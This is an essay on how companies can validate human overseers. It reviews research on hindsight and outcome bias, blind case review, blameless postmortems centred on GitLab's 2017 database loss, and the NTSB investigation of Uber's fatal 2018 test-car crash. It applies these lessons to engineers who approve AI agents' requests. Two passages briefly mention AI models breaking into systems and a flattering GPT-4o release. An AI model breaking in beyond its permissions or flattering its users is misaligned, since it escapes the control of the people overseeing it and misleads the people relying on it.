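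This need not be a mistake, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has some reason to think they were stronger than the account suggested. Fischhoff accepts this, so a second experiment asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. A third experiment asked students to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the guesses were 8.7 points too high. Incident reviewers face much the same task when they try to judge how a request looked to an engineer who didn't know what would happen next.

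The ending also changed how relevant students judged particular facts to be. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read no ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for those who read of a British victory and 4.11 for those who read of a Gurkha victory. This is a problem for reviewers looking for causes, since they have to decide which details of a case were important.

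Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size of *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) describe one of the failures, a replication with 431 people in Brazil. They preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting data, and found no significant difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, may be an earlier report of the same data, because the two summaries are almost identical.

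The wider literature is more consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect (*d*) of 0.39. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35. The effect was larger for trivia questions than for real events and case histories, so 0.39 is probably a little high for incident reviews.

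Hindsight bias also depends on what researchers ask. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable once they knew them, the reverse of the usual result. But they misremembered their earlier expectations in the usual direction, as closer to what happened. On average, hindsight bias is real but modest, and it may not affect every reviewer in every case.

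### The same decision with different luck

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to control for participants' beliefs about probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, did this by telling participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

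Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but their ratings showed the bias. The ratings of all four students who said they had ignored the outcome also showed it.

Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A doctor knows things a student doesn't, so a death could be evidence that the doctor misjudged the case. To rule out such a difference in knowledge, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants knew that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that he had no other relevant information. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

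Another of the experiments is even closer to the problem of trusting an overseer. Participants imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red deck. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

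The student who lost had made the better choice, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay. Participants lost confidence in the better decision maker because of bad luck. A company could make the same mistake when it decides which engineers should keep approving requests.

Baron and Hershey's samples were small, but their main result has replicated well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered online replication of the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect size was 1.10 when a doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Both are much larger than the average effect size for hindsight bias, but they come from a single scenario,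 and the effect might be smaller for other decisions.

Most of these participants thought the outcome *should* count. The 44 who said it should not still gave higher ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

### Experts judging other experts

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthetists rather than students or online volunteers. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

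The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The patient was harmed in both versions, so these differences reflect only the severity of the harm.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that was not told the outcome. They sent four case descriptions to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. The cases ranged from excellent to poor care, and each ended well, ended badly or stopped before the outcome. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate in three of the four cases.

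| Case | Quality of care as designed | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference. In the abdominal pain case, a bad ending roughly halved the share of doctors who thought the care was adequate. These doctors were probably showing both biases, because those who read the bad ending also estimated its likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those who read no ending.

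Outcomes also affect how doctors judge trainees. For *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 supervisors descriptions of a trainee's mistake, such as treating breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovered, and in the other the patient had the clot. Supervisors scored the trainee out of 10, where 6 is the pass mark in the Netherlands. The average score was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm.

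Experience may not help much. Years of practice made no difference in Plaum and colleagues' study, although Aiyer and colleagues cite another study in which senior staff showed less outcome bias.

### What this does to reviews of oversight

Whoever reviews the deleted backups will probably be too hard on the engineer. The company may then retrain or replace someone whose judgment was fine, and leave the misleading summary unchanged. Other engineers may respond by rejecting more requests, which would raise the false alarm rate without anyone noticing. Warning signs are also hard to weigh fairly afterwards. For example, expert testers raised doubts before OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and those doubts are bound to look more serious now than they did then.

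The opposite error is probably more common. Suppose a second engineer approves the same kind of request without opening any files. Nothing goes wrong 199 times out of 200, so there is no incident to review. If somebody reviews one of these approvals anyway, the good outcome makes the decision seem better than it was. In Plaum and colleagues' chest pain case, the share of doctors who called poor care adequate was three times as high when they knew the outcome was good as when they didn't know the outcome.

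Incident reviews can therefore leave out most negligent approvals and include reasonable ones that reviewers call negligent. Both errors weaken the premise that reviewers find the true causes of oversight failures. They also make it harder to learn from surprises because, as Fischhoff points out, people who underestimate how surprising the past was have little reason to change the rules they use to predict the future.

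### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to warn people about the bias, but this seems to do very little. The students Fischhoff tested could not ignore the outcome when told to, and Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding outcome bias is not enough to remove it. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

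Another common suggestion is that reviewers "consider the opposite" by writing down how the case could have ended differently before they judge it. This makes sense because people who know an ending may find it hard to imagine any other. But the average in Guilbault and colleagues doesn't support debiasing attempts as a group, though one technique could still work among several that don't. Van Sassen and colleagues tested something related by having supervisors write down what the trainee had done well and badly and then score the trainee again. The scores did not change significantly. An exercise like this takes a reviewer only a few minutes, so it may be worth trying, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

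The evidence is somewhat better for drawing attention to the decision maker's reasons. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which outcome bias shrank when people considered the decision maker's intentions before judging the decision. To use this in a review of oversight, the company would need a record of the engineer's reasons made before the outcome. Writing a sentence for every approval would be a real burden if engineers handle hundreds a day, and they might soon start pasting in the same one. The company could ask for reasons only when the requested action is hard to reverse.

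Hiding the outcome has the strongest support. If reviewers don't know how a case ended, the ending can't affect their ratings. Plaum and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this matters. When doctors were given no outcome, 84% rated the abdominal pain care as adequate, compared with 44% when they were given a bad outcome. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of a US government health agency, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and using an independent panel with structured criteria. But none of these experiments followed real incident reviews to see whether blind reviewers recommended better fixes.

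Reviewing decisions blind takes time, because someone has to prepare the files and remove every hint of what happened. Reviewers also lose useful information, since the outcome may reveal a danger that nobody had known about. A sensible compromise is to have one group judge the approval blind and then have another investigate the incident with all the facts. The blind group needs a record of what the engineer saw, which developers' logs often don't include. Without it, the group has to guess what the engineer knew.

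Hiding the outcome works only if reviewers also receive ordinary cases. If every case they receive ended badly, they can guess the outcome. Medical researchers already do versions of this mixing. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* reviewed patients who died, and included a small number of survivors for context. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol* describes a plan to review 4,000 hospital records, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Of these, 800 would each go to two reviewers to test how well reviewers agreed.

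These projects show that mixed reviews are practical, but they did not test whether mixing reduces bias. The main drawback is the time reviewers need, most of which goes on cases where nothing happened. Missing records are another problem. The researchers studying deaths after intensive care dropped 52 of 352 cases because records were unavailable or incomplete, and an AI developer that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose far more.

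### A blind review of one hundred approvals

Suppose an engineer has approved 10,000 requests, and ten of those approvals led to known incidents. The company draws 90 at random from the other 9,990 and shuffles all 100 together. For each one, reviewers see the request, the agent's summary and whatever else was on the engineer's screen, but not what happened next. The reviewers come from a different team, so they are unlikely to recognise the incidents, and they flag any case they do recognise.

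For each case, three reviewers independently judge whether a careful engineer with this information would have approved it. At ten minutes per case, this takes 50 hours in total. If the reviewers often disagree, the company should stop there, because their ratings are too weak as evidence about the engineer.

Suppose they mostly agree, and a majority judges six of the ten incident approvals and nine of the 90 ordinary ones to be careless. (These figures are invented.) Carelessness was then much more common among the approvals that led to incidents, so the engineer's judgment probably contributed to the incidents. But the ordinary approvals matter more, because their 10% rate suggests about 1,000 careless approvals among the 9,990 that caused no known trouble, while a review of the ten incidents alone would have found six. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for that rate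 runs from about 5% to 18%, or roughly 500 to 1,800 approvals.

The company must weight the two groups by their share of the engineer's work, because incidents make up a tenth of the sample but only a thousandth of that work. The weighted rate of careless approvals is very close to 10%, whereas adding the groups together gives 15 out of 100, or 15%.

The result could also favor the engineer. If reviewers called one of the ten incident approvals careless and nine of the 90 others, the rate would be 10% in both groups, with no sign that the incidents came from unusually bad judgment. The company should then look more closely at what the agent's summaries left out. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, though, because one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

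The reviewers judge whether an approval was reasonable given what was on the screen, so none of these figures is a miss rate. A reasonable approval can still let through a bad output if the agent's summary was false, and some of the 90 ordinary approvals may have caused harm that nobody has discovered. To count misses, someone would have to check what each request actually did.

Reviewers may also lack the same knowledge as the engineer. If nobody on either team knows that a certain command deletes backups, the reviewers will all call the approval reasonable. Reviewers with ten minutes per case may also notice things that an engineer with ten seconds could not, in which case the workload is partly to blame.

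Finally, the sample contains only approvals, so it can't show how often the engineer rejects good requests. Adding some rejected requests, with the engineer's decision also hidden, would take a few more hours and provide some evidence about that.

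## A software postmortem without blame: GitLab's 2017 data loss

A blind panel can judge how an engineer should have interpreted a request, but only the engineer knows how they actually interpreted it, and they may not disclose that if they expect punishment. The software industry addresses this problem with the blameless postmortem, an incident review that describes what people did without assigning fault.

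John Allspaw made the case for blameless postmortems in 2012 at Etsy, an online marketplace where he later became chief technology officer. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, which he reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes, shames or retrains an engineer who contributed to a failure. Engineers then trust their managers less and stop volunteering details. Managers lose touch with how people do the work, faults stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Allspaw wants engineers to be able to explain what they did and what they assumed without fear. He still considers them accountable, because he expects them to help prevent a repeat.

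Allspaw drew on research into accidents. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses "Bad Apple Theory" to describe the idea that a company can eliminate errors by removing careless people. *Behind Human Error*, a book by David Woods, Dekker, Richard Cook and others, contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. In a "first story", human error is the cause. In a "second story", the error results from deeper weaknesses in the organisation, and investigators have to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) quotes Cook's view that complex systems always contain hidden flaws, and continue to run because they have spare safeguards and people who can keep them working despite the flaws.

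Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in a 2016 book on how the company runs its services, recommends much the same approach. Teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem, such as any loss of data or a failure of monitoring. Whoever writes the postmortem assumes that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". Google traces this culture to aviation and healthcare, although hospitals are confused about blame too. AI developers have also taken it up. Anthropic appealed to blameless practice in July 2026 when it reviewed break-ins by its own models.

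### What happened at GitLab

GitLab.com is a website where software teams store code and track their work. In early 2017 its database ran on two servers. The primary did all the work, and the secondary kept a live copy so it could take over if the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company lost data from both.

On the evening of 31 January, spam and a background job overloaded the primary database. The job was deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 the secondary had fallen so far behind that engineers had to wipe it and copy everything across again. The copying tool then hung without printing anything. This was normal, since the tool waits silently for the primary to start sending data, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention it and the colleague who knew was not around.

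At about 23:30, one engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left stray files on the secondary and decided to empty its data directory. The engineer ran the command on the primary by mistake, noticed after a second or two, and stopped it. According to GitLab's first account (2017), only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained.

The engineers went looking for a backup.

| Safeguard | What the engineers found |
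|---|---|
| Daily database backup | The storage folder was empty |
| Email alerts about failed backups | The receiving mail server had rejected them |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks | Nobody had enabled them for the database servers |
| Live copy on the secondary | Engineers had already wiped it |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |

The daily backup had failed because of a version mismatch. The database ran on version 9.6 of its software, but the backup job ran on a different server, where the installer found no database and defaulted to version 9.2. The older tool stopped with an error each time. The system emailed an alert about each error, but the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had left the disk snapshots off because it assumed its other backups were good enough.

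GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that someone had made by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. GitLab's first account identifies that person as the engineer who later deleted the database. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the snapshot, it would have lost almost a full day of changes.

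The postmortem is a good example of the candour that Allspaw wanted. A log could show which command the engineer ran and on which server, but not that the engineer thought it was the other server or suspected stray files. GitLab published all this without naming anyone. The engineer had added their own name to an internal document and was happy to make it public, but GitLab decided to redact names in future because others might feel differently.

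### Safeguards that fail without an incident

GitLab doesn't say in the postmortem when its backups stopped working. The missing backups didn't affect users until 31 January, so nobody had any reason to complain before then. GitLab's *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* (2016) describes an outage that took the site down two months before the data loss. Engineers ended it by running a command that cleared wasted space from an overgrown table. They didn't need a backup for that, so the outage would not have revealed whether there was one.

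A backup can easily stay broken for a long time if a company tests it only when an incident happens. Suppose a company needs to restore its database about once every three years, at unpredictable times. If its backups stop working today, there is a 72% chance that a year will pass before anyone needs them, and about an even chance that two years will. A weekly test restore of the latest backup would find the fault within a week.

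GitLab's alerts didn't help because they were designed to report only failures. When no email arrived, the backups might have worked, or both the backups and the alerts might have failed. An alert that goes off when it doesn't receive confirmation of a successful backup avoids this weakness.

Human oversight can fail in the same way. An engineer who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them causes no incident until one of the requests is dangerous. A second engineer may have the job of reporting careless approvals, but if the reports go to a mailbox that nobody reads, the company may conclude that the first engineer is doing well.

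GitLab's review did ask the right questions. It used the "five whys" twice, and the second chain ended with the finding that nobody had regularly tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. GitLab's plans included monitoring the backups, automatically testing that they could be restored, and appointing an owner for data durability. These are strong fixes because they check the safeguard directly, without waiting for another disaster, but GitLab drew them up only after it had lost data.

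The first chain of whys shows how a review can leave a human judgment unexamined. It went from the deleted directory back to the overload and ended with the abuse report, where GitLab blamed a system that made it "too easy to overlook the details of those reported". That is a failed human check, and improving the system was a reasonable response. But GitLab didn't estimate how often its staff wrongly accepted abuse reports, and this one came to light because it contributed to an outage. GitLab also didn't ask in this chain why the engineer had mistaken one server for the other. It addressed that mistake in its list of improvements, which included clearer command-line labels to show which machine an engineer was using.

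Reviews can sometimes find a weakness before it causes a loss. Nash recounts a near miss at GitLab in 2019, when an engineer noticed that a database server in the test environment could not reconnect to another service after a restart. A security certificate had expired, and the team had lost the key needed to make a new one. The live site was still running only because its existing connections had stayed open. If they had been interrupted, the servers would have rejected new ones. Nash argues that companies should study near misses because they reveal gaps in people's knowledge before serious harm occurs. However, GitLab still depended on someone noticing the problem on a test server.

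AI services may depend on this kind of luck more than other software does. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Part of the reason is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many monitors were also adapted from tools for ordinary software, which can detect a server that fails to answer but may miss a bad answer, so users often had to report bad answers themselves. The monitors for AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

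### Evidence that postmortems work

Google's chapter credits the company's postmortem culture with fewer outages and a better experience for users, but gives no figures. Allspaw also argues from experience and doesn't compare companies that punish engineers with companies that don't. It is very plausible that fear makes people hold back, but neither source shows that blameless reviews prevent failures.

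There is better evidence on whether companies do what their reviews recommend. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) followed up 477 incident reports written between 2015 and 2024 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The reports contained 1,362 planned actions, 30% of which had no link to any record of further work, though some of these may have been carried out anyway. Engineers had completed 72.6% of the 810 linked tasks and abandoned 10.9%, and the rest were still open. Hospitals carry out 45% to 70% of planned actions, but the completion rates aren't really comparable because Wikimedia's leaves out the unlinked actions.

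The Wikimedia work was slow. Half of the closed tasks had been open for more than 68 days, compared with 29 days for a sample of other tasks, and a quarter had been open for more than 447. The few tasks marked as emergencies closed quickly, but overall Pope and Sillito found no correlation between a task's priority and how long it stayed open. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), written by three Google employees, calls lack of follow-up the most common shortcoming in the thousands of postmortems Google had conducted. Google's engineers closed high-priority actions faster on average, but the high-priority actions still open were almost as old as the trivial ones.

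A completed action may still fail to prevent a repeat, and the data on repeats are patchy. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* reports that 18.8% of incidents closely resembled an earlier one, 10.7% were entirely new, and the rest fell somewhere in between. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) covers a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service, where 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. If other companies take as long as Wikimedia to complete their fixes, most repeats would happen before the fix. Few incidents came back after 20 days, which could mean that the fixes worked or that the original problem passed on its own.

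*Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (Saha and Hoi, 2022) examined more than 2,000 incident investigations at the software company Salesforce and found that incidents kept recurring throughout the period they covered. Engineers took about as long to resolve repeated incidents as new ones. Saha and Hoi attributed this largely to the lack of a good way to reuse findings from earlier investigations.

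Organisations that should be especially careful have similar problems. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, two of whom co-wrote the study. The centre learned from failures informally and inconsistently, and the same kinds of failure kept recurring. The engineers were short of time, and knowledge was lost when people left.

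Public reports don't fill the gap. The largest collection is the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID. By March 2022 it held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations, going back to 2008. That is about three per organisation in 14 years, so it must omit nearly all incidents. The VOID (2024) has since drawn on more than 10,000 reports, but companies still choose what to publish, and Nash describes the earlier collection as including social media posts and news articles as well as full postmortems. Researchers can use it to study how companies describe failures, but not to measure how often reviews prevent them.

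Some practitioners doubt that finished actions are the right thing to count. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, an engineer at the software firm Honeycomb says his company stopped tracking them because they were mostly things the team would have done anyway. Allspaw complains in the same article that most incident reports are "written to be filed, not to be read or learned from". Chris Evans, co-founder of a company that sells incident software, describes "blameless buck-passing", in which teams under pressure to prevent any repeat avoid naming people but still try to shift the blame.

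### Measuring raters without blaming them

Google's assumption that everyone did the right thing with the information they had is a good rule for getting people to talk, but validating an overseer requires checking whether the assumption is true.

If an incident review leaves out who made each judgment, readers can't tell whether the errors were spread across raters or concentrated in one. Suppose ten raters check equal numbers of answers about medicines, and together they miss 10% of the dangerous ones. Each rater might miss about 10%, or nine might miss 2% each while the tenth misses 82%. In the first case, the company should probably look at the instructions or the workload. In the second, it should find out what is going wrong for the tenth rater and recheck all of that rater's past work, which may already have gone into a reward signal.

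Statistics from blameless postmortems have the same limitation. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* summarises thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%. The leading root causes were faults in software (41%) and failures of the development process (20%). Presumably, some of these outages happened after someone approved a change they should have rejected, but Google's categories don't show how many such approvals there were, either in total or for each person.

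Counting incidents per person would be a poor substitute, because an engineer who handles the riskiest changes will probably have more incidents than an equally good colleague. Google rightly warns against stigmatising people or teams who produce many postmortems.

Measuring individuals can also support the blameless view. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking how likely the next person is to cause the same problem, and whether a new employee or a sleepy engineer at four in the morning could have caused it. A company could test this by disabling the dangerous action in a copy of the request and placing the copy among the normal work of ten engineers. If seven approve it, the request is misleading and there is little point in blaming the first engineer. If none do, the company has some reason to look more closely at that engineer.

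The usual reply to the conflict is that a company can measure people without punishing them. It could plant known errors in every rater's work and send the results only to a team that has no say over pay or contracts. This test has the advantage of not depending on candour, since the company will see a mistake even if the rater declines to explain it. The company could then use planted errors to measure how often raters make mistakes and blameless reviews to learn why.

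The separation is hard to maintain once someone acts on the results. If a rater misses 30% of dangerous answers, the company should stop giving that rater medical questions. A rater paid by the task may then lose income, and will reasonably see this as punishment whatever the company calls it. Even retraining can damage trust, and Allspaw lists it alongside shaming in his cycle of blame. Raters who fear the test may also start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise their false alarm rate.

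A company could make the separation more believable by publishing its thresholds in advance, paying raters for work they lose, and keeping individual scores out of incident reviews. These steps seem worth trying, but there is little evidence on whether raters would believe such promises, and contractors whom a company can drop without explanation have the least reason to believe them.

Many safety practitioners take a middle position called "just culture", in which an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but holds people responsible for serious misconduct. Allspaw describes it as an effort to balance safety and accountability. O'Reilly's *Embracing the Human Elements* excludes gross negligence and harmful acts from this protection, but says human error should never count as a cause. This is more realistic than a promise never to blame anyone, which a company would probably break if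 an engineer sabotaged its systems.

It is hard to decide where honest mistakes end and negligence begins. Because of outcome bias, reviewers may draw the line more harshly after an approval has led to harm. Allspaw thinks that the people doing the work should help to draw it, because managers don't know enough about the work to do it alone. That may suit engineers at Etsy better than raters on short contracts, who seldom have such influence. Before an incident, a company could at least write down examples of negligence, such as approving requests without opening them.

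Just culture also helps a company decide whether to discipline a rater, whereas validation tests whether the rater is accurate. A rater can be honest and careful and still miss 30% of dangerous answers, perhaps because the questions require medical training. Another may break the rules by pasting every question into a chatbot, yet be very accurate. Under just culture, the company would protect the first rater and might discipline the second, and both decisions could be fair. But the first rater still shouldn't be checking answers about medicines, and the company needs a way to reassign them without disciplining them, much as an airline grounds a pilot who fails an eye test.

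## The investigation of a fatal self-driving test car crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A human overseer, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake.

GitLab's review relied on an engineer's willingness to explain a mistake. The Tempe investigators depended less on candour because they had video of the overseer and could check her account against other records. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, spent 20 months on the case. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), examines a human overseer at work in unusual detail.

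### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
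| 5.2 | Changes the classification to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Back to "unknown", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Back to "bicycle", now in the car's path; detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
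| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

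Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If, after the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its system avoided a collision in 17.

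Uber had accepted more misses from its software in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to catch the misses. But the software gave the operator no alert when the delay began. Earlier in the trip, the software had sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She responded well when alerted, but in an emergency she had to notice the danger herself. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

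### How investigators could examine the operator

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no activity from her in the last 19 minutes. Video from a driver-facing camera showed her taking out a phone before the trip and placing it at the bottom of the console. She then looked towards that spot for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

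The phone was out of the camera's view, but records police obtained from video-streaming companies showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. Police also tested whether she could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, an officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle near the site while another drove the same car slowly towards it. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

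What Vasquez was looking at remained in dispute. Her lawyers said in 2023 that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The streaming records can't settle this because they show only what was playing. In either case she wasn't watching the road, but if the lawyers were right, Uber's own messages were part of the problem, and a ban on personal phones would not have prevented that distraction.

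The investigators also had legal powers and independence that company reviewers lack. Police obtained warrants for the car's data, and the NTSB has a mandate from Congress to investigate transport accidents. The NTSB depended on Uber, a formal party to the investigation, for most of the data about the company's software, but it could compare some of that data with records from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, and the two agreed. The NTSB also had no product or staff to protect in the investigation, whereas AI developers generally choose who reviews their incidents.

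An AI developer could copy part of this by recording what was on an engineer's screen and how long the engineer spent on each request. The recordings would reveal an engineer who approves requests without reading them, but they would be much less useful for a rater who reads two answers carefully and prefers the wrong one, because on video that rater looks the same as one who chooses well. Vasquez's failure was easier to study than most failures of judgment because investigators could see where she was looking.

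### How Uber supervised its operators

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to pay less attention as an automated system proves reliable.

When Vasquez began her training in mid-2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. That autumn, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people. The change removed a second observer, who might also have objected to a television show playing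 during a drive.

Uber banned operators from using phones while driving but seldom checked whether they complied. Managers usually watched video from the driver-facing cameras only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had never been disciplined, and had received a performance award at the end of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it was not evidence that she watched the road.

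Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) quotes a supervisor who said Uber avoided live checks because "we didn't want the operators thinking that we were just spying on them". Such trust can encourage people to speak up, as advocates of blameless reviews want. But Uber also relied on trust instead of measurement, so it had little idea what its operators were doing.

Uber's managers would have found almost nothing about inattentive operators in the company's incident record. From September 2016 until the crash, Uber listed 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two, a passing pedestrian vandalised it. In the remaining two, a test car hit a bent post, and an operator hit a parked car while swerving to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

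At least one employee saw a problem before the crash. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. According to Wired, Miller complained that some operators seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged a car about every other day in February. Miller wanted Uber to go back to two people per car. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, later called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, but it could not have influenced Miller's warning, so the email is especially useful evidence.

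### Evidence for automation complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four half-hour flight simulator sessions, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures.

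When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that an operator who only has to watch the road should do well, but Uber's change to one operator added the tablet to that job, which moved operators towards the condition in which participants did badly. The sessions were also short compared with a shift spent circling the same streets.

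The wider literature also links a system's reliability to how well people monitor it. According to research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people notice more failures when a system fails more often, though still fewer than when they do the task by hand, and both experts and novices become complacent. Even overseers who look up in time may have difficulty, because people who supervise automation passively may struggle to understand a failure and choose the right response, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

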